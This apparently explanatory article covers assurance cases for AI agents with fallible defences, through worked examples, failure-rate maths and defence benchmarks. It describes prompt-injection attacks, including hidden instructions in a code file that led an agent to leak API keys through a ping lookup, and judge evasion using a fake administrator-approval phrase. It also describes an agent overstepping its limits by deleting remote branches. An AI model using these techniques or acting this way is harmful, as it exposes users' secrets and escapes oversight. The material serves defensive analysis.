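# Writing honest assurance arguments for AI agents whose defences can fail

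## What an assurance case is, and why agent controls can fail

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, it is usually called a safety case. British operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written such cases for decades, and since 2024 AI developers have adopted the method for their own systems. Many of those systems are now agents, which take actions on computers as well as answering questions. The defences around an agent mostly lower the chance of harm without ruling it out, which makes an honest case hard to write.

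### How an agent can do harm

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that work with computer systems on a user's behalf by calling tools in a loop. A tool is any program the model can operate, such as a web browser, a command line or an email search. Suppose someone asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary to a file. The model requests a search, gets the results as text, requests the full messages, and then requests a write to disk. The model's output at each turn triggers the next action, and no programmer wrote the sequence beforehand.

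Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. One is overeager behaviour, where the agent works on the user's task but goes further than the user would approve. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a parallel line of work on a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another reason is an honest mistake, where the agent misunderstands what an action will affect and, for instance, treats a shared resource as a test copy. A third is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic reported that it did not see this in practice, though it checks every model it releases.

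The remaining reason is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss eleven real attacks on agents, most of them of this kind. In one, the attacker hid instructions in a code file. Claude Code read the file, opened another file that held API keys (the passwords programs use with each other), and ran the network command `ping` on a domain name that included the keys. `ping` begins by looking up the domain name, and this lookup sent the keys to the attacker's server. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly let `ping` run without it. Forbidding agents to follow any instructions they read would be a poor fix, because an agent learns to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation.

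Developers defend against all this by training models to refuse, running classifiers over what the agent reads and does, monitoring the agent, and asking a human for permission. Each of these defences sometimes fails. Claude Code's users accept 93% of the permission prompts they see, and Anthropic reports that people stop paying close attention after many prompts. Anthropic also built a classifier to approve actions in the human's place, but it let through 17% of the dangerous actions in a test set of 52 real overeager actions.

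### A small case, written out

In the branch example, a firm never wants its coding agent to delete a branch on the shared server. Every request to change a branch reaches the server in one fixed format, and a short program there rejects any request that would delete one. The firm's top claim is "The program rejects every request from the agent to delete a shared branch." Two subclaims support it: "The program passed an adequate set of tests" and "The program now running is the one that passed." The evidence for the first is the test results and a description of how the engineers chose the tests. The evidence for the second is the server's version records.

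Something still has to connect the subclaims to the top claim, and this is the argument proper. The format allows only one way to ask for a deletion, the tests covered it, and a short program with no random element treats the same request the same way every time. So if it refused in testing, it will refuse in use. (The layout adapts a testing example from Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*.)

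Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams, in one of two notations. Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, in the early 1990s. Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE, comes from the consultancy Adelard. The firm's case translates into them like this:

| Statement in the example | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| The program refuses every request from the agent to delete a shared branch | Top goal (a rectangle) | Top claim |
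| One way to ask for a deletion, covered by the tests, and a program that always behaves the same way | Strategy (a parallelogram) | Argument |
| The program passed an adequate set of tests | Supporting goal | Subclaim |
| The program now running is the one that passed | Supporting goal | Subclaim |
| Test results, account of how the engineers chose the tests, version records | Solutions (circles) | Evidence |
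| Every change request goes through the program | Assumption (an oval marked "A") | Claim marked as an assumption |

Under the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), the diagram amounts to an assertion that the two supporting goals, if true, are enough to establish the top goal. The SCSC working group that maintains the standard states that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, finds that the notations differ mainly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows, though CAE puts more weight on written justification and GSN on structure. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* makes the argument box optional where the intended audience will find the link straightforward. The link is rarely straightforward for AI agents, so an author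 would do well to fill in the box.

Now suppose an engineer edits the program the day after the tests. The test results are still accurate, but they describe a different program. This is a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning in the case. Rushby compares defeaters, as ways an argument can go wrong, to the hazards of a system, and he gives this same example of tests run on software other than the software under consideration. The subclaim about versions answers this defeater. Removing it would leave the doubt unanswered, yet the shorter case would look just as good.

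### From reactors to language models

The practice started in the British nuclear industry. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, revised in 1965, which brought in licensing and the requirement for a safety case, as Sujan, Habli and colleagues recount in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016). A licence condition set by ONR, the British nuclear regulator, requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Offshore oil came next, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation, as Thompson and Taylor note in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018). Railways followed in 1994, when privatisation was splitting the network among many companies,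 and defence procurement in 1996.

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, treats a safety case as a way to get regulatory approval for a service. Aircraft certification does not require one, and aircraft have an extremely low accident rate. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation built on safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted the method because setting out the reasoning seemed better than leaving it implicit, which is a decent reason but does not prove that the method prevents accidents.

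In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace how the idea reached AI. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues, and separately Buhl and colleagues, proposed safety cases for the most capable AI models, both citing the method's record in other industries. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research agenda that year, and its researchers later published templates, including one for arguing that a model is not capable of serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues criticise this work for focusing on the decision to deploy, whereas the older practice covers a system from design to decommissioning.

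A firm that runs an agent has often bought the model from another company. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that such a customer gets the AI but not the oversight environment that the developer's claim depends on. The customer then has to design its own controls and make its own case for them.

### What the older cases had that an agent lacks

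Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that classical assurance depends on near-complete understanding of the system. The engineers must know how it works, what its hazards are, how the design removes or reduces each one, and how they can be sure they did all this correctly. Testing can't replace this understanding when the stakes are high. Regulators want catastrophic failures in airliners to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type, or roughly one failure in a billion hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and the engineers know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running another n hours without failing. Testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, which is 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running in parallel.

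A formula in Rushby's 2017 lectures shows what understanding adds. Let $p_{nf}$ be the engineers' confidence that the system has no faults of the kind that matter, and $p_f$ the chance that a faulty system fails on any one demand, where a demand might be a flight or a command. The probability of getting through n independent demands without a failure is

$$P(n) = p_{nf} + (1 - p_{nf})(1 - p_f)^n$$

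As the number of demands n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. So if engineers have studied a design closely enough to be 90% confident that it has no critical faults, they can put the chance of surviving any number of flights at 90% or more. Test flights and early service raise that chance further.

When a language model serves as a guard in the system, the first term vanishes, because we already know the model makes mistakes of the kind that matter. A guard that misses 1% of harmful commands has about a 37% chance of stopping a hundred of them in a row, and less than a 1% chance of stopping five hundred. Engineers can't restore the first term by studying the design. Training sets the millions or billions of numerical weights that produce the model's behaviour, and they hope that a model that does well on its training examples will do well on similar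 ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider near-complete understanding of such a system infeasible.

The firm could keep its short program, and for some dangers it should, since a limit that holds whatever the model outputs needs no understanding of the model. But the program also blocks deletions that users want. Whether "clean up old branches" covers a particular branch on the server depends on what somebody meant, and no short program can work that out. If the firm hands the question to a language model, the reasoning in its small case no longer holds. Users can phrase a request in endless ways, so no set of tests covers them all, and the model may give different answers to the same input on different runs. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem with self-driving cars. They would like to surround the AI with simpler guards that engineers fully understand, but a guard that has to detect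 other vehicles on the road needs machine learning itself.

The trusted computing base is the part of a system that everything else depends on for security. On an ordinary computer, it includes the processor feature that prevents memory marked as data from being run as code. Christodorescu and colleagues ask readers to imagine relying on a version of that feature that works only with some probability. Anyone whose security depends on a language model is in roughly that position. If a model correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. Nobody can prove that the model will always enforce a policy, and attackers can use search and optimisation to find harmless-looking inputs that get through. Christodorescu and colleagues call provable defences on such a base "challenging—perhaps impossible", and they list guaranteeing security with a probabilistic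 base as an open problem.

Failure rates are not new to assurance. A claim can include one, such as a probability of failure on demand below one in ten thousand, an example given in an October 2024 technical note by Bloomfield and Rushby. But an attacker, unlike a worn valve, can vary an attempt until it falls in the 1% that a control misses, so last month's measured rate may be a poor guide to next month's losses. A measured rate is more likely to hold for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, because nobody is searching for the inputs that trigger them. A misaligned model that worked to get around its monitor would be more like the attacker. In all of these cases, nobody writing an assurance case can honestly put "the agent is safe" or "the agent is secure" at the top on the strength of such controls. They have to work out what they can truthfully argue when every important defence sometimes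 fails.

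## Stating a claim that the evidence can support

A charity has an AI agent that reads donor records, answers staff questions and sends emails. Its instructions forbid it to disclose confidential donor information. Testers give it 10,000 tasks and never see a leak. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, which uses this example, lists four statements that people might go on to make:

- Observation: "We saw no leak in those 10,000 tests."
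- Evaluation: "The model passed the test suite."
- Generalisation: "The agent will not disclose donor information in use."
- Impossibility: "The agent cannot disclose donor information."

People often slide from the observation to the impossibility without noticing, though the two need quite different evidence.

The observation needs only a record of the tests and a dependable way to recognise a leak. A checker that searches the agent's emails for donors' surnames would miss a message about the widow on Mill Lane who left the charity her house. To say that the agent passed, the testers also need a pass mark chosen beforehand, and readers need to know what the suite contained, since 10,000 rewordings of one question would be easy to pass. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Here the testers measured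 the agent's responses to 10,000 particular requests.

The generalisation is about requests nobody has sent yet, so it needs evidence that the test requests resemble the real ones and that the charity is running the version the testers examined, with the same tools and permissions. Even then, "will not" is too strong, because testing can only support a limit on how often the agent leaks. An agent that leaks once in 10,000 tasks on average has about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 test tasks without a leak.

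No number of tests can show that the agent is unable to disclose donor records. That requires an explanation of what stops it. It might be enough if the charity had given the agent no access to the records and somebody had checked the permissions. The instruction not to disclose them isn't enough, because it is only more text for the model to take into account. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) changes how the model behaves but doesn't guarantee what it will do in every case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems that come with guarantees, but its approach requires three things the charity doesn't have: a mathematical model of the world, a precise specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model.

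### The bounded claim

An author who stops claiming that a failure "cannot" or "will not" happen must still state the conditions under which the weaker claim holds. Engineers, for example, rate a metal rod for a stated load, time and temperature. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* uses this example to argue that a safety claim needs a standard the system could fail to meet.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard form for such claims about agents. Their working draft, sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons, is for banks and insurers, though they think the approach could work elsewhere. The claim is that an agent functions reliably within its operating boundary. For a deployment $D$, they write the boundary as

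$$S(D) = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C)$$

$T$ is the autonomy tier, and $O$ is the operating setting, which covers the use, the data, the customers and the jurisdiction. $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the permitted and prohibited kinds of action. $C$ is the control envelope, meaning all the controls around the agent, from approval prompts to limits on its passwords. The tiers adapt the levels that engineers use for automated driving:

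| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over when it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the work | Nobody needs to |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts one at a time | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a task of many steps, while a person approves every action that matters | The person, who is there throughout |
| T3 | Handles the whole task within its limits and asks for help when unsure or when a set trigger occurs | A person, after a handover |
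| T4 | Acts without approval, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, by moving to a tested safe state |
| U | Unknown, because nobody has specified the limits or the fallback | Undefined |

Each part of the boundary has a check that could prove the claim false. The claim about the setting fails if the agent keeps working outside it, for example if a market research agent accepts an instruction about margin calls. The claim about actions fails if the agent's permissions allow an action that is not on the permitted list, even if the agent has never taken it. The claim about controls fails if a control is documented but missing from the running configuration.

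The tier is harder to check because it depends partly on how people behave. A firm may set its agent to ask for approval before every important action and call the deployment T2. If the logs show people approving by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify it as T3, whatever its settings. They look at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. They also suggest inserting wrong but harmless proposals, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Claude Code's users have a 93% acceptance rate and might well fail such a test.

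Hsu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that works at T2 on a bank's internal software. It may read code, run tests, draft code and open a pull request (a proposal to change the shared code). It may not merge or deploy the change, alter branch protections or read secrets. A person approves every merge, the agent's access token allows only what the job needs, and a log records every step. The claim lapses after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially.

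Hsu and colleagues make each of these claims about one deployment, defined by its model version, surrounding software, tools, credentials, hosting and owner, because a model with read-only access to a test environment poses a different risk from the same model with live credentials. A vendor's test of its own product can serve as evidence but can't replace a claim about what the customer is running. Platforms on which staff build their own agents get a separate claim, which states a limit on what any agent there can do. One counterexample would refute that claim, so Hsu and colleagues base it on how the platform is built and use hostile testing to look for a counterexample.

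Hsu and colleagues also write that the claim no longer holds once the agent operates outside its boundary. If the coding agent gets round its permissions and merges its own change, a careless reader could conclude that it has left the boundary and that the claim therefore never covered this worst failure. An author should count every prohibited action as a failure of the claim, and keep "out of scope" for choices people make, such as using the agent on a customer-facing system.

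The other weakness is the word "reliably". One of the minimum requirements for the coding agent's claim is that the agent attempted no catastrophic action during the test run, but this describes only the test. The boundary defines where the claim applies, but the author still has to state how often the agent may fail there.

### Failure rate and confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, distinguish confidence in a claim from a probability inside it. If we are 99.9% confident that an agent has no critical faults, it will probably never fail critically, but there is a small chance that it has a fault and fails all the time. An agent that avoids critical failures on 99.9% of tasks does fail, about once in a thousand tasks. They advise anyone arguing for a particular failure rate to put it in the top claim, so that the argument has to justify it.

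They also show how the two kinds of probability combine. With $p_{nf}$ (confidence that there are no critical faults) and $p_f$ (a faulty system's chance of failing on one demand) as before, the overall chance of failure on a demand is

$$p_{fail} = (1 - p_{nf}) \times p_f$$

Regulators of early nuclear protection systems seem to have assumed that the system was faulty, which sets $p_{nf}$ to zero, and asked for enough testing to show $p_f$ below 1 in 1,000. Had they accepted 90% confidence that there were no faults, showing $p_f$ below 1 in 100 would have supported the same claim with far less testing. An author whose guard is a language model can't reduce the testing this way, because $p_{nf}$ is zero and the whole claim rests on the measured failure rate.

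The author also cannot take a failure rate from a standard. Aviation regulators treat the strictest level of DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, as enough to meet their target of one failure in a billion hours. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers of the most advanced AI have no equivalent.

Barrett and colleagues explain confidence with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts a sunny day, and past records show that such forecasts come true 19 times out of 20, or 95% of the time. The 95% describes how far to trust the forecaster, and it would mean the same if the forecast were itself a probability, such as a 30% chance of rain.

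One published template uses the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". A reader can't tell how sure the author is, or what would count as unacceptable. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), showing that a system engineers understand well poses no unacceptable risk means showing that its failures are rare enough and mild enough. The paper cites an international standard that classifies failures by likelihood and severity. A failure with less than one chance in ten million is "incredible", one that causes a single death is "critical", and one that causes several deaths is "catastrophic". Somebody still has to decide which combinations of likelihood and severity are acceptable.

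A claim such as "at most one harmful action in 10,000 tasks, held with 90% confidence" is specific enough for a reader to use, although the author must still define a task and a harmful action. A firm that runs 10,000 tasks a day could have a harmful action every day and the claim would still be true, so its managers can decide whether they would accept that.

The charity's 10,000 clean tests don't quite support such a claim. The table shows how much confidence they would justify in several claims, assuming that the tests resemble real tasks, the results are independent, and the author initially thought every failure rate equally likely.

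| Claim about leaks | Confidence after 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| The agent never leaks | 0% |
| At most 1 in 100,000 tasks | 10% |
| At most 1 in 10,000 tasks | 63% |
| At most 1 in 5,000 tasks | 86% |
| At most 1 in 2,000 tasks | 99% |

A clean test run doesn't support the claim that a defence never fails, because a very small failure rate would explain the result almost as well. To claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 with 90% confidence, the testers would need about 23,000 clean tests.

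The same evidence can justify much more confidence in a weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues describe two strategies. A developer can claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all and accept low confidence, or claim that the chance of harm above a stated size is below a stated percentage and perhaps justify higher confidence. The second strategy is open to abuse, because a developer could be nearly certain that an agent leaks on at most one task in ten, and the claim would be useless. The charity should decide what leak rate it can tolerate before it sees the test results.

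### Absolute and relative claims

An author who can't defend a number may prefer a comparison. Bloomfield and Rushby mention "no worse than the old one" as a possible top claim for a new system. For a classifier that approves an agent's actions, the natural version is "no worse than a human clicking approve". One advantage is that testers can show both the same actions, so a test set with too many hard cases makes both look worse. The comparison also fits the decision many firms face about whether to replace the human with the classifier.

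However, the relative claim doesn't show how often the human misses dangerous actions. Suppose users catch half of all dangerous actions and the classifier catches 83%, as Anthropic's did in its small test. The relative claim is then true by a wide margin, but about one dangerous action in six still gets through.

Total harm can rise even though the classifier is a better judge of any single action than the user. If one action in a hundred is dangerous, a user who reviews a hundred actions a day might let through one dangerous action every two days. With the classifier in charge, nobody has to wait for a click, so the agent might take a thousand actions a day. Ten of those would be dangerous, and the classifier would miss 1.7 of them on average, more than three times the user's daily average.

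Often nobody has measured how many dangerous actions human reviewers miss. A 93% acceptance rate doesn't show this, because most of the requests may have been harmless. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* warns that historic human performance, taken out of context, may be a poor benchmark. Someone who approves ten requests a week probably reads them more carefully than someone who approves hundreds. Testing reviewers with wrong-but-harmless proposals, as Hsu and colleagues suggest, would measure their miss rate. An author who compares a defence with human reviewers should state both rates: "The classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, and our reviewers miss 50% of the same ones."

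### Rewriting a claim about prompt injection

Suppose the charity wants its agent to answer donors' emails, and the supplier offers this assurance: "Our agent is protected against prompt injection." (The details and numbers from here on are invented.)

"Protected" might only mean that the agent has a filter, and then even a successful attack would not prove the claim false. The author first needs to name the failure, which here is that a stranger sends an email with a hidden instruction and the agent replies with a donor's details. The claim then becomes "No instruction in an email will make the agent reveal one donor's details to someone else." An attack could refute this claim, but a filter that sometimes misses attacks cannot support it, because the claim is absolute.

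The scope comes next. The claim covers version 14 of the agent, working at T3, where it answers routine emails itself and passes the rest to staff. It may read an email, look up a donor's record and reply to the sender, but it may not write to anyone else or change a record. A classifier screens incoming emails, and a short program releases at most one donor's record per email. Nobody has tested the agent with attachments, so the claim excludes them and the charity must not let the agent open them.

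The author also has to describe the attacker. Long (2026) notes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety arguments usually deal with intended use and leave out hostile use, and Hsu and colleagues leave the adequacy of cybersecurity to other frameworks. Here the attacker is an outsider who can send the charity any number of emails but has not seen the agent's instructions or its classifier. If the 10,000 clean tests were ordinary staff requests, they are not evidence that the agent can withstand this attacker.

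The charity therefore hires testers to act as attackers. They send 300 attack emails and none succeeds. The calculation behind the table above gives 95% confidence that at most 1 in 100 such emails would work. But the testers reused ideas across emails, so the results were not really independent, and the author lowers the confidence to 80%. That figure is a judgement, and the author should explain the reason for it in the case.

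A successful attack gives a stranger one donor's name, address and giving history, and the charity can't take back the email that disclosed them. Severity classes based on deaths and injuries don't measure this kind of loss, so the author describes it in plain words. The attacker can also keep trying. If 1 in 100 attack emails works, someone who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of getting at least one record.

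Last is the expiry date. The author borrows the one-month limit from the coding agent's claim, along with the rule that a material change ends it sooner. Because this claim involves an attacker, it should also end if somebody publishes a method that beats the controls. The finished version reads:

> Until 5 January 2027, version 14 of the donor agent will reveal another donor's details in response to at most 1 in 100 attack emails. This assumes that the agent is answering routine emails with its classifier and one-record limit switched on, and that the attacker is an outsider who has not seen its instructions or classifier. We are 80% confident in this claim. Each successful attack would permanently expose one donor's name, address and giving history, and an outsider who sent a hundred emails might well succeed. The claim does not cover instructions in attachments. It ends early if we change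 the model, tools or controls, or if anyone publishes an attack that defeats them.

The charity's trustees may well read this and refuse to go ahead until a member of staff approves every reply that contains a donor's details.

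## Separating enforced limits from controls that sometimes miss

The charity's claim about its donor agent relies on a classifier that screens incoming emails and a short program that releases at most one donor's record per email.

The program is an enforced limit, a restriction that no agent output can exceed as long as its stated assumptions hold. Other examples are a spending cap, a list of approved email recipients, a sandbox (a closed-off part of a computer where the agent runs), and not giving the agent a password. An author can write that the agent "cannot" exceed such a limit, "provided that" the named assumptions hold.

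The classifier is a probabilistic control, which stops some harmful actions and misses the rest. It supports a claim like "misses about 5% of attacks similar to the ones we tested". Training is also a probabilistic control. Its guarantee is only statistical, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, and depends on the model's input.

### Which rules a program can enforce

Whether a rule can be turned into an enforced limit depends mostly on the rule. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. One rule caps how much money it may send to any one person in a day. A program can enforce this exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient, if it has a trustworthy clock. Another rule forbids emailing personal information to anyone not on an approved list. Enforcing this rule requires a judge to decide whether an email contains personal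 information, and that judge will make mistakes.

The mistakes also depend heavily on the input. Ray took 35 harmful requests, added a short phrase to each claiming an administrator had approved it, and showed them to 11 language-model judges. For eight of the judges, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. A miss rate therefore means very little without a description of the inputs used to measure it.

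Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a guard that reads each of a model's outputs before anyone uses it. They prove that if the model could produce any text at all, a guard that blocks everything forbidden and passes everything else exists only when an algorithm can decide, for every possible text, whether it is forbidden. An algorithm can easily check text for banned phrases, but none can decide for every script whether it will ever delete a file, because a script might delete files only after a long calculation ends, and no algorithm can tell in general whether a calculation will end.

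A monitor that watches the script while it runs doesn't have to predict what the script will do, because it can block the delete command when it comes. It is exact if it sees every action and can stop each one, so the result is a reason to prefer controlling what an agent does over judging the text that asks for it. This advantage disappears when the harm is in the content, as with an email that gives away a secret. Amer and colleagues recommend writing rules about such content as a tolerated error rate, for a stated use and a stated adversary. Their theorem puts no lower bound on the average error, so it doesn't show that classifiers are inaccurate.

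*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules in three benchmarks, for an airline's customer service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%), and all but five of those needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the person asking to cancel it. The other rules concerned tone, making things up, following a procedure in order, and common sense. When the rules appeared only in the model's instructions, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one that code could have enforced. The highest rate occurred when users were trying to cause a violation.

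The 74% figure is probably too optimistic for a coding agent. Of the 80 benchmarks Hong and colleagues reviewed, only five had checkable rules covering all of an agent's tasks, and all five were for specialised agents with a few fixed tools. Also, a language model wrote the medical rules.

Some rules become enforceable when rewritten. The airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and deciding whether the customer has asked takes judgement. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". This rule is enforceable, but it differs from the original, so the writer of an assurance argument can claim only that the agent cannot break the new rule.

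### A fixed rule can still miss

Suppose a filter always blocks emails containing the word "transfer". The claim "no email containing 'transfer' gets through" is then sound. But the firm wants to stop fraudulent payment requests, and an attacker can write "move the money" instead. For the claim that no fraudulent request gets through, the filter is a control with an unknown miss rate. Authors should therefore ask whether a control guarantees the particular claim they are making, not just whether it behaves consistently.

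*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) offers a scale for this, called Verification Autonomy Levels, which grades a check by where its standard comes from and what a pass guarantees.

| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's own word | Nothing | A prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions |
| L1 | Rules a designer wrote | That the input satisfied the rule | A keyword filter |
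| L2 | An independent record or known answers | That the items checked are correct | A classifier trained on labelled examples |
| L3 | A property that an algorithm can fully decide | That nothing was missed for one property, within a declared domain | A sandbox |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | That nothing was missed across that domain | A formally verified payment contract |
| L5 | A check for any property whatever | Impossible | None |

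The step from L2 to L3 is from correctness to completeness. In one of Yin's tests, a system gave 2 as the answer to a maths problem whose answers were 0 and 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that answer but couldn't reveal the missing 0. A security test has the same weakness. A gate that stops every attack in the test has handled those attacks correctly, but the test may have left others out.

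Completeness holds only inside a domain that the author declares beforehand, in terms a reader can check. Defining the domain as "whatever the solver manages to solve" would make the guarantee circular. Yin also warns that a level does not measure reliability, since an L2 check can be right more often than an L3 check. Roughly, an author can write "cannot" at L3 and above, but needs to give a miss rate below L3.

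### Two defences with the same score

Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, tested whether the distinction matters in practice. The experiment used a small agent, running on a DeepSeek model, that could transfer money, send emails and delete files. It covered 20 legitimate scenarios and 30 malicious ones, each with 12 attack variants, for a total of 360 attacks. An attack counted as a success only if it actually changed something, such as a balance or a file.

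Yin compared two stacks of two defences. One stack combined a confirmation gate with argument checks. The gate ran a high-risk tool only if the platform had recorded the user's confirmation, and ignored any written claim that the user had agreed. The argument checks compared recipients, file names and amounts with fixed lists and ranges. The other stack combined a warning in the model's prompt with a keyword filter.

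Yin also ran each defence alone, and then let an attacker see why an attempt had failed and rewrite it, for three rounds.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | After three rounds of rewriting | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | Not reported | 20 of 20 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 0% | 0 of 20 |
| Keyword filter | 20.0% | 46.7% | 20 of 20 |
| Confirmation gate | 0% | 0% | 20 of 20 |
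| Argument checks | 6.7% | 20.0% | 20 of 20 |
| Gate and argument checks | 0% | 0% | 20 of 20 |
| Warning and keyword filter | 0% | 0% | 0 of 20 |

No attacks succeeded against either stack, but for different reasons. With the gate, the model proposed the malicious action in about half the attacks, and the gate blocked it every time. With the warning and filter, the model still proposed the action in 23% of attacks but mostly left out details such as the recipient, so nothing happened. With this second stack, the model also completed none of the legitimate requests.

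After seven rounds of rewriting, attacks got past the keyword filter 83.3% of the time. The rate stayed at 0% for both the gate and the prompt warning, even when Yin tried specifically to break the warning. This part of the experiment therefore doesn't show that a 0% rate is fragile when it depends on the model's refusals.

The evidence for that is weaker and comes from AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection. Of 576 banking attacks, 4.3% succeeded with no defence, 1.9% against the warning stack and 0.5% against the gate stack. The difference between the two stacks could be due to chance. The warning stack completed more of the tasks here, 88% against 80%, although it had completed none in Yin's own test. In AgentDojo's other three settings (travel, office work and Slack), the gate stack was not measurably better than no defence.

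The 0.5% was three attacks, all of which changed a password. The gate always enforced its rule, which was to compare the recipient with an approved list, but the rule didn't cover password changes because they have no recipient. Yin found that it didn't cover AgentDojo's emails either. The email check looked for a field called "recipient" or "to", but the email tool used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check never ran.

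A confirmation gate also depends on the confirmations being trustworthy. Yin cites an earlier study of a similar gate, where attack success rose from 0% to 8.8% when 10% of the confirmation records were forged. Genuine records can mislead too, because they show only that somebody clicked. The rule that no high-risk tool runs without a recorded confirmation is an enforced limit, but people's judgement about what to confirm has a miss rate.

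The study is small. Yin built the test agent, the scenarios and all four defences, and ran most of the tests on one model. Yin also graded 22 published defences on the scale, and two language-model raters agreed on 20 of them. But the raters came from one model family and may share errors, and no human rater took part. The experiment is best read as a clear demonstration that two identical scores can have different causes, but it is poor evidence of how much better one stack would do elsewhere.

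### What existing agent defences enforce

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four properties that an agent would need in order to carry out its user's intent faithfully under attack, and compares 11 defences against them. Five of the defences are for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs add-ons written by its community.

| Property | An example of failure | Coverage among the 11 defences |
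|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity: every action traces back to the user's instructions | An email tells the agent to forward the user's files, and it does | Full in CaMeL, partial in most others |
| Data flow integrity: data goes only where it may go | Passwords from a settings file end up in an emailed report | Full in CaMeL, partial or absent in most others |
| Judgment integrity: irrelevant text doesn't sway a decision | A paper praises itself and gets a better review | Partial at best |
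| Tool integrity: a tool does only what it declares | An image tool secretly copies the user's keys | Partial in the OpenClaw defences, absent elsewhere |

No defence covers all four. CaMeL comes closest to an enforced limit. It works out which tools to call from the user's request alone, so a malicious email read later can't add a step, and it tracks where each piece of data came from. However, many tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it reads, and CaMeL's design prevents this. Qu and colleagues graded the defences on their designs without attacking them, so "full" means that the design supports a proof, but the software may still have bugs.

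There may never be an enforced limit that protects the integrity of an agent's judgement. A program can prevent an email from influencing which tools an agent uses, but an agent reviewing a paper has to read it, and the text can influence the review. Anyone whose assurance argument depends on the agent's judgement will have to state a miss rate.

### Limiting how much and how often

Most agents need both kinds of control. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) suggests using probabilistic monitoring for early warning and hard blocking for severe violations, but found no study comparing the two on the same tasks. An assurance case uses enforced limits to bound the size of a loss and probabilistic controls to bound how often losses happen.

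Suppose a shop lets an agent pay refunds (the numbers are invented). It receives 40 improper requests a day, a classifier misses 5% of them, and no refund exceeds $200. A separate program stops all refunds once the day's total reaches $2,000. If $n$ is the number of improper requests, $m$ the miss rate, $v$ the largest refund and $C$ the cap, then

$$\text{expected daily loss} \le \min(n \times m \times v,\; C)$$

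The classifier misses two requests a day on average, so the shop should expect to lose up to $400 a day. If the misses are independent, the classifier will let through five or more requests about one day in twenty. With refunds of up to $200 each, the shop could lose $1,000 or more on such a day. A keyword filter would help only by catching requests that the classifier misses.

Now suppose somebody posts a wording that beats the classifier every time. All 40 requests would succeed, and without the cap the shop would lose up to $8,000 a day, or more as others copied it. The cap limits the loss to $2,000 a day even if the classifier fails completely, and the shop can rely on this without knowing the miss rate or the number of improper requests. The shop still needs to notice the failure, because a month at the cap would cost $60,000.

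The shop's claim might read:

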